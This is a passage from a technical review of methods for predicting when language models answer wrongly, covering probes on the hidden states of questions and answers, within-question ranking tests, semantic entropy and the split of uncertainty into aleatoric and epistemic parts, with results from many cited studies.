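This is linear in ŷ, so the sampling noise averages out over many questions and the best prediction is still p. Extra samples make each label more accurate, but they can't make up for having too few questions.

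The argument depends on how people will use the model. If a system always decodes greedily, its users care about the greedy outcome, so a greedy label is the right one. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled answers at temperature 1 and did not test how well the resulting probes work when the model runs at other temperatures.

They tried both kinds of label on three question sets, with five models of up to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt included a passage to answer from, so missing knowledge matters less than in trivia. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five models. For each model, the last column uses the best of the detectors that are given the answer.

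| Question set | Probe on question, greedy label | Probe on question, error-rate label | Best detector that sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.749 | 0.780 | 0.826 |
| Natural Questions | 0.708 | 0.729 | 0.734 |
| HotpotQA (needs several facts) | 0.622 | 0.650 | 0.715 |

Error-rate labels added two to three points on average. The largest gain was eight points, for Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA. For two other models on HotpotQA, the scores with the two labels are identical to two decimal places of a percentage point, which is odd for probes trained on different labels. Error-rate labels made scores worse on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where the answer is a single token. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 0.744 to 0.570.

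The remaining gap to detectors that see the answer averages half a point on Natural Questions and 6.5 points on HotpotQA, where it reaches 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Miftakhova and Zaytsev think the gap grows with the length of the answer and the amount of reasoning, because generation then has more effect on whether the answer is correct.

For Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions, the question probe scored higher than the answer probe, 0.815 to 0.773. The answer probe in that comparison used only the hidden states of the answer tokens, and some information about the question may be harder to extract from those.

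### Predicting errors from difficulty alone

Bulut tested how well difficulty predicts errors without using hidden states or text. Each answer was scored by its leave-one-out pass rate, which is the share of the model's other answers to the same problem that were correct. On 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems, this score had an AUROC of 0.873, with a 95% interval of 0.870 to 0.876.

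For 92% of the problems there was only one other answer, so the score recorded whether that answer was right. The AUROC of a yes-or-no score is ½ + ½(a − b), where a is the chance that the other answer is right when the scored answer is right, and b is the same chance when the scored answer is wrong. An AUROC of 0.873 therefore means that a and b differ by about 75 percentage points. As with the reruns in *Unsatz*, this gap estimates the share of the variance in correctness that comes from which problem the model is answering, which is roughly three quarters here. The true share may be higher, because the dataset was built in a way that narrowed its range of difficulty.

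Bulut repeated the test on 64 questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, using 256 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The AUROC was 0.917, with an interval of 0.875 to 0.938. Each question has four options, so some of the right answers are lucky guesses, which would tend to lower the AUROC.

This score shows that a pooled AUROC of around 0.9 on real answers can come from difficulty alone, as the calculations with hypothetical accuracies suggested. It doesn't prove that published probes get their results from difficulty. Nobody could use the score as a detector, because computing it requires the correct answers.

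### What the view leaves open

This view is compatible with answers containing further information. In all 12 of Bhatnagar and colleagues' combinations, the detector did better with the answer than without it. The view also doesn't imply that a question-only probe can detect when an unlucky sample has made an answer wrong, or that the probe's score measures ignorance rather than some other kind of difficulty.

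Whether detectors rely mostly on the question also depends on the task. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its hidden states would predict its own errors, then trained probes at the end of the prompt and at the end of the answer. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the prompt probe had an AUROC of 0.81 and the answer probe 0.92. On MedQA, a set of clinical exam questions, the AUROCs were 0.63 and 0.83, so the question supplied well under half of the answer probe's advantage over guessing.

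A classifier given only the question's text scored 0.74 on BBH and 0.53 on MedQA. Alkiek and colleagues conclude that hard BBH questions can be recognized from their text, whereas success on a medical question depends on whether the model has learned the relevant fact. The fine-tuning also widened the gap on MedQA, adding 0.12 to the answer probe's AUROC and at most 0.04 to the prompt probe's.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that using the answer also helped in financial question answering. For all three models in the study, a probe on the average hidden state of the answer tokens outperformed one on the last token of the prompt. Some of the answer probe's advantage may come from averaging over many tokens, since the prompt probe used only one.

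The view doesn't extend to detectors that use a different model from the one that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) ran both the prompt and the answer through observer models that hadn't written the answer. A probe at the last prompt token had an AUROC of about 0.52, barely above chance, while one near the end of the answer had 0.63 to 0.70. An observer's hidden states at the end of the prompt may reflect how hard the question is for that observer, and the model that wrote the answer may get different questions wrong.

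### Does a detector that sees the answer use the same signal?

One objection to the view is that two detectors can have similar scores for different reasons. A probe on the question might detect obscure topics, while a probe on the answer might detect a mistake in the working. If both scored about 0.8, this wouldn't show that the second probe's score also depended on the topic.

The objection is sound, and the small gains from adding the answer don't rebut it. Suppose a detector combines two independent signals, one from the question and one from the answer, and each is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Let z be the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability equal to the AUROC. Then z² for the combination is the sum of z² for the two signals. For the averages in *DRIFT*, z² is 0.77 with the question alone and 1.11 with the answer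 included. The difference of 0.34 corresponds to an answer signal with an AUROC of about 0.72 by itself. The same calculation for MedQA gives an AUROC of 0.81. A gain of four points can therefore come from an answer signal that detects wrong answers fairly well by itself, so "nine tenths of the lead over guessing" may understate how informative the answer is.

But the extra signal might still be about the question. Some models in *No Answer Needed* replied "I don't know" to questions with very low probe scores, and the researchers marked these replies wrong. Such a reply is evidence that the question is hard for the model, so it would improve a detector's predictions even if the detector couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

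Results from probes on the start of an answer are just as ambiguous. Kirin used a probe on hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and kept only cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. Its inputs included the prompt's hidden states, so the 0.758 doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

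Part of the case for this view is that difficulty alone can produce most published scores, so anyone who says that a detector recognises wrong answers needs a test in which difficulty can't help the detector. In one such test, Bulut compared answers to the same problem and found that a probe with a pooled AUROC of 0.849 did no better than chance.

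## The view that detectors read the particular answer

Bulut's probe did no better than chance on answers to the same problem, but several other probes have done much better. Their results are the main evidence that hidden states carry information about the particular answer, beyond how hard the question is.

In an early study, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden state at the last token. Later studies use their detector, SAPLMA, as a baseline. But the false statements were fabrications, not mistakes the model had made. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues point out in *Inside-Out* (2025) that models often assign low probability to fabricated answers, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect improbable text instead of false text. The best support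 for the view that detectors read the particular answer comes from studies that use wrong answers sampled from the model.

### Probing the words that carry the answer

In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, call such words the exact answer tokens. They used greedy decoding to generate answers from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, and trained linear probes at different points in the text. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on trivia, maths word problems and Winobias, where the model must say which of two professions a pronoun refers to.

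| Where the probe reads | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, Winobias | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Probes already did fairly well at the end of the question, but their scores fell as the model wrote its opening words, then peaked at the exact answer. If the question and answer signals were independent, as in the earlier calculation for *DRIFT*, the answer signal would need an AUROC of about 0.90 by itself to raise the score from 0.72 to 0.92. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, a probe on the base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.51, about chance, at the end of the question and 0.69 at the exact answer.

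The researchers' method for locating the exact answer may have inflated these gains. For open-ended questions, they searched the reply for the reference answer, and asked a language model to find the answer only if that search failed. The method used therefore depended on whether the reply was right, and a probe could pick up any consistent difference in where the two methods placed the answer. A probe on the last token of the reply avoids this problem. It beat the question probe by 4 to 10 points for Llama, but for Mistral the difference ranged from −5 to 2 points.

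These tests used one answer per question, so they can't show whether a probe ranks answers to the same question correctly. The signal also seems to depend on the kind of task. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on datasets other than the training set, the probes rarely beat a score based on the model's outputs for the answer tokens.

### Choosing among 30 answers to one question

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and picked the one that the exact-answer probe scored highest. A score based only on the question would be the same for all 30 answers, so any advantage over a random choice must come from differences between the answers.

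They sorted the questions by the pattern of the sampled answers. The table shows how often each method of choosing an answer gave a correct one for Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions.

| Pattern in the 30 answers | Greedy | Random | Most common | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time, right at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
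| One right and one wrong answer about equally common | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, right at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |
| No answer at least half the time | 6% | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| All questions | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |

When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once, but the probe picked Blaenavon. On maths problems where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer, the probe chose a right answer 82% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. The probe can't have done this by picking the model's most common answer, because that answer is wrong on these questions.

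Users couldn't get the large gains in the middle rows, because sorting questions into those rows requires knowing the right answers. They could get only the overall gain over taking the most common answer, which is four points on trivia and 13 on maths. On questions the model mostly got right, the probe did worse than taking the most common answer, which was almost always right, and chose a wrong answer 11% of the time.

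Choosing answers with the probe beat choosing at random in all 12 combinations of four models and three tasks, and beat choosing the most common answer in nine. This is strong evidence that the probe uses information about the particular answer. The result is more impressive because the probe was trained on one greedy answer per question, so its training did not require it to separate answers to the same question. However, the possible leak from locating the answer applies here too.

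Probes on the hidden states of the greedy answer also predicted the pattern of answers that a question would draw, which is a property of the question. On trivia, they identified questions that would draw many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse at identifying questions on which the model would keep repeating one wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67.

### Ranking answers that the model almost never gives

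Gekhman and colleagues made the comparison within questions their main measure. For a question q and a score S, they take every pair of a right answer a and a wrong answer b and compute

K = share of pairs with S(q,a) > S(q,b).

This is the within-question AUROC, except that ties count as 0 instead of 0.5. K is therefore 0 for a question-only score and about 0.5 for random scores. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the score ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

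They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, then had another language model grade them. For 64% of the questions, the model hadn't produced the reference answer, so they added it.

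They then compared external and internal scores. The external scores use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden states of the question and answer together.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each question with that correct answer and with one wrong answer sampled at temperature 2, so recognising the question did not help the probe. They chose this design because ordinary training data might teach a probe only to recognise which questions the model knows, but they did not test whether ordinary data has this effect.

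The probe had a higher average K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its relative lead over the best external score, which was always P(True), averaged 40%. The lead was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

One question to Gemma was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Right? | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
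|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it scores every answer below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject the right answers as well as the wrong ones. The example is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, because a score that simply favoured answers repeating a word from the question would also put both Volvo answers first.

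For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. In some of these cases, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. The researchers found this in 7.2% of all questions when they counted only reference answers with a probability below 0.01. They conclude that a model can hold a fact yet almost never state it.

The probe may instead have learned what reference answers look like, because every right answer in its training data matched the dataset's reference answer exactly. Testing this would require a probe that sees the answer without the question, and the comparison did not include one. Appearance alone seems unlikely to pick out someone's spouse from a list of other people's names, but it might contribute to some of the rankings.

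Accuracy rose only slightly when the researchers used the probe to choose an answer. Averaged over the three models, greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions, the most probable sampled answer on 22.3% and the probe's top choice on 23.7%. At least one sample was right on 44.3% of questions, so the probe chose a right answer only slightly more than half the time when one was available.

### Intermediate answers in a chain of reasoning

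Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether hidden states reveal which of these answers are right. They split each chain of reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find and grade the answer in each part, and trained a probe on the hidden state at each part's last token.

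With six open-weight models and four sets of maths and logic problems, the probes generally had AUROCs above 0.7. The highest was above 0.9, for a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths. The scores were also fairly well calibrated, with an average gap between predicted and actual accuracy of at most 0.10 in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set. But good calibration doesn't show that the probes read the answer, because a score equal to the model's accuracy on each problem would also be well calibrated.

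In the study's most relevant test, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was applied one tenth of the way through a part and predicted whether that part's answer would be right with about 65% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 69% halfway through, 74% just before the end and 79% at the end. The early accuracy could come from the difficulty of the problem or from earlier attempts at it, but the later rise suggests that more information became available to the probe as the model worked towards this particular answer.

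Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model once an intermediate answer scored high enough, which saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. A score based only on the question might achieve a similar result by stopping the model at its first answer on easy problems and letting it continue on hard ones.

The study doesn't separate these explanations, since its AUROCs mix answers to different problems. Researchers could use the same data for a better test by computing the AUROC within each chain that contains both right and wrong intermediate answers. They would also have to account for an answer's position, because a probe could score well just by favouring later answers if those are right more often.

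### Flagging individual names and dates

A long reply may contain dozens of facts, so a single score for the whole reply is of limited use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token as the model writes it, targeting entities such as names, dates and citations. Each entity gets the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only a few of them, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

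Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the training data with the help of web search. Its labels matched a human's on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The training labels were therefore fairly noisy.

On long replies from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe that scores individual tokens had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also scores individual tokens, but uses a neural network instead of a linear probe.

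A question-only score would be the same for every entity in a reply, so it couldn't show which ones to check. A probe that scores tokens can, but much of its success may still come from the difficulty of individual facts within the reply. When a model writes "She was born in" and then a year, the probe's score may reflect how often the model gets obscure birth years wrong, rather than whether this year is wrong. Obeso and colleagues took one reply per prompt, so they couldn't compare different years at the same point in the text. Resampling from just before the year would provide that comparison.

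Their probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, although the probes were trained on entities. This makes it less likely that the probes had learned only which kinds of entity tend to be wrong, but they may still have learned a more general signal that the next step is hard.

### Subtracting the question's direction

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried to reduce the influence of the question directly. Let h_Q be the hidden state at the end of the question and h_A the one at the end of the answer. Their method, question-answer orthogonal decomposition, removes the part of h_A that points along h_Q:

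v = h_A − (h_A·h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q.

A small neural network then classifies the answer using v, taken from selected layers and dimensions.

This detector, trained on general questions and tested on biomedical ones, had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.78 across four models with 2 to 30 billion parameters. SAPLMA, which uses h_A unchanged, had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.64. Adding the question's hidden state as a second input improved the results by 2 to 8 points in all 16 combinations of model and dataset when training and test questions came from the same datasets. But it made the results worse for all four models when the detector was trained on general questions and tested on biomedical ones.

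It is tempting to conclude that v contains only information about the answer, but subtracting one direction leaves most of the information about the question in place. Suppose h_A = m + d, where m is the average hidden state over all answers to the question and d is how this answer differs from the average. With u as the unit vector along h_Q,

v = (m − (m·u)u) + (d − (d·u)u).

The first bracket is the same for every answer to the question and is usually not zero, so a probe can still use it to estimate difficulty. Bulut used centring, which subtracts all of m and so prevents this.

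Yao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. For Qwen3-14B, a measure of how strongly the hidden states reflect the question's subject area fell from 0.207 to 0.114 after the subtraction, so much of that information survived. A detector that saw only the question also did well on the biomedical questions, scoring 0.71 and 0.73 for the two larger models, compared with 0.77 and 0.78 for v. Yao and colleagues did not test several answers to the same question, so their results are better evidence about transfer to new subjects than about whether the detector reads the answer.

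### Could the wording alone explain the results?

Comparing answers to the same question rules out difficulty as an explanation, but the right and wrong answers may still differ in style. If people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, a probe could learn to recognise the writer.

Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested for this in systems that answer questions using retrieved documents. A detector in these systems is supposed to check whether the documents support the answer. They ran a model on the documents, question and answer together, and again on the answer alone, where the hidden states can't reflect any conflict between the answer and the documents.

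On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, the probe given the full input had an AUPRC of 0.97. AUPRC measures detection much as AUROC does, but its chance level is the share of positive cases in the data. A probe given only the answer achieved 80.6% of the full-input probe's improvement over chance. If half the answers were positive cases, the answer-only probe would score about 0.88. On another set, for which Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the wrong answers, the answer-only probe did almost as well as the full-input probe. It did much worse on TruthfulQA, where people had written the answers, and adding the question helped modestly.

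An answer-only signal can reflect whether the answer is true as well as its style. "Paris" is neither right nor wrong without a question, but "Paris is the capital of Germany" is false by itself, and a model may detect that. An answer-only test therefore gives an upper limit on how much of the result comes from style.

This problem affects some of the highest scores in the field. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) ran three models on answers supplied by benchmarks, usually one right and one wrong per question. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000. Question difficulty can't explain these scores, because each question contributes equally to the right and wrong answers. Methods that sample new answers from the question alone scored close to 0.5, as would any score based only on the question.

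But the wording of the answers could explain much of the probes' accuracy. The AUROC was 0.997 or higher on HaluEval, where language models had written the wrong answers, and 0.904 to 0.915 on TruthfulQA. Aiersilan also divided the data by label instead of by question, so the right answer to a question could be in the training set and the wrong one in the test set. Without an answer-only control, we can't tell from these scores how much the probes depend on whether the answer fits the question.

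This objection applies less to the studies that resample the model's own answers, because the same model wrote nearly all the right and wrong answers. Those answers may still contain other cues to whether they are right. For example, a fraction is an implausible answer to a question about how many people were on a bus. A probe that detects this is reading the particular answer, even if it doesn't use any hidden knowledge of the right one.

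Models that did not write an answer can also pick up much of the signal that it is wrong. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could detect false entities in text written by others. In *Grounding Probes*, observer models read the retrieved documents and the reply, and probes on their hidden states, averaged over the reply, had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. These figures pool replies from six models with error rates from about 10% to over 50%, so recognising which model wrote a reply would have helped the probes. But an observer has no access to the writer's hidden states, so the probes must have used the text and what the observer could infer from it.

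A probe that depends on wording is useful for catching wrong answers as long as the wording cues stay the same, but those cues may change with the subject or the writer. For Qwen3-14B, Yao and colleagues found that SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.82 on biomedical questions when they trained it on such questions, and 0.55 when they trained it only on general ones.

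## The view that the target is the whole distribution of answers

Some researchers want a detector to describe all the answers a model might give, and then estimate how much of their spread comes from missing knowledge. The spread alone doesn't show this. Suppose a model gives each day of the week a probability of 1/7 when asked to "Name any day of the week", and does the same when asked on which day some obscure person was born. Every measure of spread has the same value for both prompts, but any day is a right answer to the first, while six in seven answers to the second are wrong.

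The spread of guesses about the birth is epistemic uncertainty, because a model that had learned the date would always give the same day. Answers to "Name any day of the week" also vary, but that spread is aleatoric uncertainty, because no further information would make one day a better answer than another.

The cause of the spread in answers affects what a system should do next. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, argue that if a system lacks a fact, it should look it up or decline to answer, and that it should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. If a clear question has several right answers, the system can give one of them.

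### Semantic entropy

The entropy of the exact texts a model produces overstates its uncertainty, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to solve this problem, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a journal version in *Nature* in 2024. It works in three steps:

1. Sample N answers to the question, typically ten, at a temperature above zero.
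2. Group the answers by meaning. A separate language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so they go in the same group.
3. Let p_k be the share of the N answers that fall in group k, and compute H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

Suppose that a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, and that six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. With natural logarithms,

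H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differed. Grouping makes a large difference. If the six Canberra answers came in three wordings (used three times, twice and once) and the Sydney answers in two, the entropy of the exact texts would be 1.70.

The formula doesn't use the correct answer. If the model had answered Sydney six times and Canberra three times, H would still be 0.90, but the error rate would be 70% instead of 40%. Semantic entropy predicts errors only because a model's answers tend to be more consistent when they are correct, and it misses errors that a model repeats every time.

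Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is also harder when the answers are long. Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, blame this step for semantic entropy's poor results on science questions with pictures. They turn each answer into a vector and measure how closely the vectors point in the same direction. Their method avoids the yes-or-no decision about meaning, but it still gives every answer to a question the same score, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5.

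### Predicting semantic entropy with a probe

Sampling ten extra answers per question takes a lot of compute, so Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a single run of the model in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. For each question, they saved a hidden state from one greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and used them to label the question as having high or low entropy. They trained the probe to predict that label from the hidden state, which required no reference answers.

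Across several models and four question sets, probes at the end of the answer predicted the label with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. Probes at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, did only slightly worse.

Some of this accuracy comes from simple cues. Probes on Llama 2 7B scored very high on the biomedical dataset BioASQ, even on early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because many BioASQ questions require a yes or no, which limits how many different answers the model can give. A probe can therefore do well by recognising these questions.

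Another test suggests that the probes also respond to the information available to the model. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probes' predictions fell too, although their training data included no such passages.

Kossen and colleagues also used the entropy probes to predict wrong answers. On the kinds of question used in training, these probes performed about as well as probes trained on correctness, with average differences of less than 3 points of AUROC in either direction. On new question sets, the entropy probes were better by 2 to 10 points on average. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. They also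 suggest that probes trained on correctness may learn which subjects are hard in the training data, which doesn't help on new subjects.

An entropy probe learns to predict a property of the question, even when its input is the hidden states of an answer. Its label measures the spread of ten other answers and would be the same if the greedy answer had been different. So the probe is not trained to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Error rates are also a question-level target, but someone has to mark the answers to calculate them.

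### Splitting the entropy in two

Semantic entropy measures the total spread. The standard way to divide it, which the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sets out, imagines many models that all fit the training data. Let θ be the parameters of one such model, x the question and y the answer. Then

H[p(y|x)] = E_θ[H[p(y|x,θ)]] + I(y;θ|x).

The left side is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and researchers interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It is large when the models disagree, and researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

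If seven models each spread their answers evenly over the week when a user asks them to name any day of the week, their average entropy is ln 7, or about 1.95, and the mutual information is 0. If each model is certain of a different day when the user asks about the obscure birth, the average entropy is 0 and the mutual information is ln 7. The total is the same for both questions, but the formula attributes it to different sources.

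*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the mutual information requires θ to be random, and a trained network has only one θ. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because they all come from the same network. Semantic entropy estimates that network's entropy, H[p(y|x,θ)], which the formula would count as aleatoric even if all of it came from ignorance.

Training many large language models just to compare their answers would cost too much. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), there is no practical way to estimate the mutual information for models of this size. That study splits the variance instead, as does *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026). If p is the probability that a model gives to a particular answer, then

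total variance = E_θ[p(1 − p)] + Var_θ(p).

This is the law of total variance again, but applied to different models answering one question instead of one model answering different questions.

Even a real set of networks might not reveal ignorance. If the training text never mentions the date of birth, each network may learn to assign each day of the week a probability of 1/7. Because the networks then agree, the mutual information is 0, and the formula counts their shared ignorance as aleatoric. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves the related result that training networks to predict outcomes can destroy the epistemic signal in their disagreement, even when the training gives them the right incentives.

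### Varying the question instead of the model

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, keep one model and vary the question. Given "Who is the president of this country?", a language model writes clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US." The main model then answers each clarified version. With C for the clarification,

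H[p(y|x)] = I(y;C|x) + E_C[H[p(y|x,C)]].

This looks like the standard formula, but the aleatoric and epistemic labels are swapped. Disagreement between the answers to clarified versions of the question now counts as aleatoric, because it comes from the question's ambiguity. If the model is sure of one name for the US and another for France, and the two clarifications are equally likely, the average entropy is 0 and the mutual information is ln 2.

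Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 questions from AmbigQA, which are labeled as ambiguous or clear. The mutual information identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. The AUROC rose to 0.898 with clarifications from the dataset, so finding the possible meanings is a large part of the difficulty. Hou and colleagues also imitated a set of models by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo five different sets of worked examples. The resulting aleatoric estimate averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions.

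The method handles "Name any day of the week" badly. The question needs no clarification, so the method assigns the whole spread of ln 7 to the term that is supposed to measure ignorance. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation requires ambiguity to be the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they focus on measuring ambiguity.

Ignorance can also distort the ambiguity estimate. If a model knows nothing about either meaning of a question, it may make the same guesses for both, so the mutual information is 0 even though the question is ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) criticises answer-based methods for mixing the model's knowledge into the estimate. It estimates ambiguity directly from the possible interpretations, which also saves the compute needed to answer each one.

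The labels depend on how the versions of a question differ. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) rewords questions instead of clarifying them, and counts disagreement between the answers to different rewordings as epistemic. That makes sense if the rewordings all mean the same thing, since a model that knows the answer should give it every time. But a rewording can easily narrow an ambiguous question, and then disagreement is evidence of ambiguity.

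### Comparing a small model with a large one

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, use a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, while "Vänern is" could continue in many ways. When a small model's next-token prediction is uncertain, they count that uncertainty as epistemic if the large model's prediction is confident, and as aleatoric if the large model's prediction is also uncertain.

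In the main test, the small model's entropy was always between 2 and 3 bits, while the large model's was either near zero or in the same range. Probes trained on the small model's hidden states had to predict which of the two cases applied. With LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy. The same probe scored 0.82 on code.

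These scores are strong evidence that hidden states contain information about the source of uncertainty that can't be read from the amount of uncertainty alone. But the main test left out cases where the large model's entropy was intermediate. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy for the 7- and 65-billion-parameter pair fell from about 85% to about 75%. The labels also depend on which facts the large model has learned. If neither model has learned the obscure person's date of birth, both are uncertain, and their uncertainty is labeled aleatoric even though it comes from missing knowledge.

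A second method by Ahdritz and colleagues runs without a large model. They give the small model the text, one possible next token, and then the text again. The small model should tend to copy this token if it lacks the relevant knowledge, and be less affected by it if it has learned that many continuations are possible. They repeat this for several likely tokens and use the lowest resulting entropy.

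This predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.7 when the small model was LLaMA 7B, but only 0.61 when a 30-billion-parameter model was paired with a 65-billion-parameter one. It barely beat chance on Pythia, another model family. Removing the marker that separates the hint from the original text reduced the AUROC for LLaMA 7B to 0.56. The result therefore seems to depend heavily on how a model learned to use its context.

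Iterative prompting, which Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, also tests how easily a model changes its answer. It adds misleading information to the prompt and treats a robust answer as a sign of knowledge. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues object in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025) that language models often change their answers when a prompt conflicts with what they know.

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower case, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Epistemic uncertainty here means uncertainty that more examples would remove. The method adds extra queries to the prompt and uses the results to calculate an upper bound on the aleatoric uncertainty, which gives a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty.

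### Tests on questions with several right answers

Researchers have mostly tested uncertainty measures on trivia, where each question has one right answer. Tomov and colleagues show why this makes the measures look better than they are. They compare the model's distribution of answers, p, with a true distribution, p*:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

They define aleatoric uncertainty as H(p*) and epistemic uncertainty as KL(p*‖p). The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions match and grows as the model gives less probability to answers that are likely under p*.

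If only one answer is right, H(p*) is 0 and the epistemic uncertainty is −log of the probability that the model gives to that answer. A model whose answers are widely spread can't give a high probability to any of them, including the right one, so high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can also be high when entropy is low, because the model may give a high probability to a wrong answer, but this is rare if the model does well on average.

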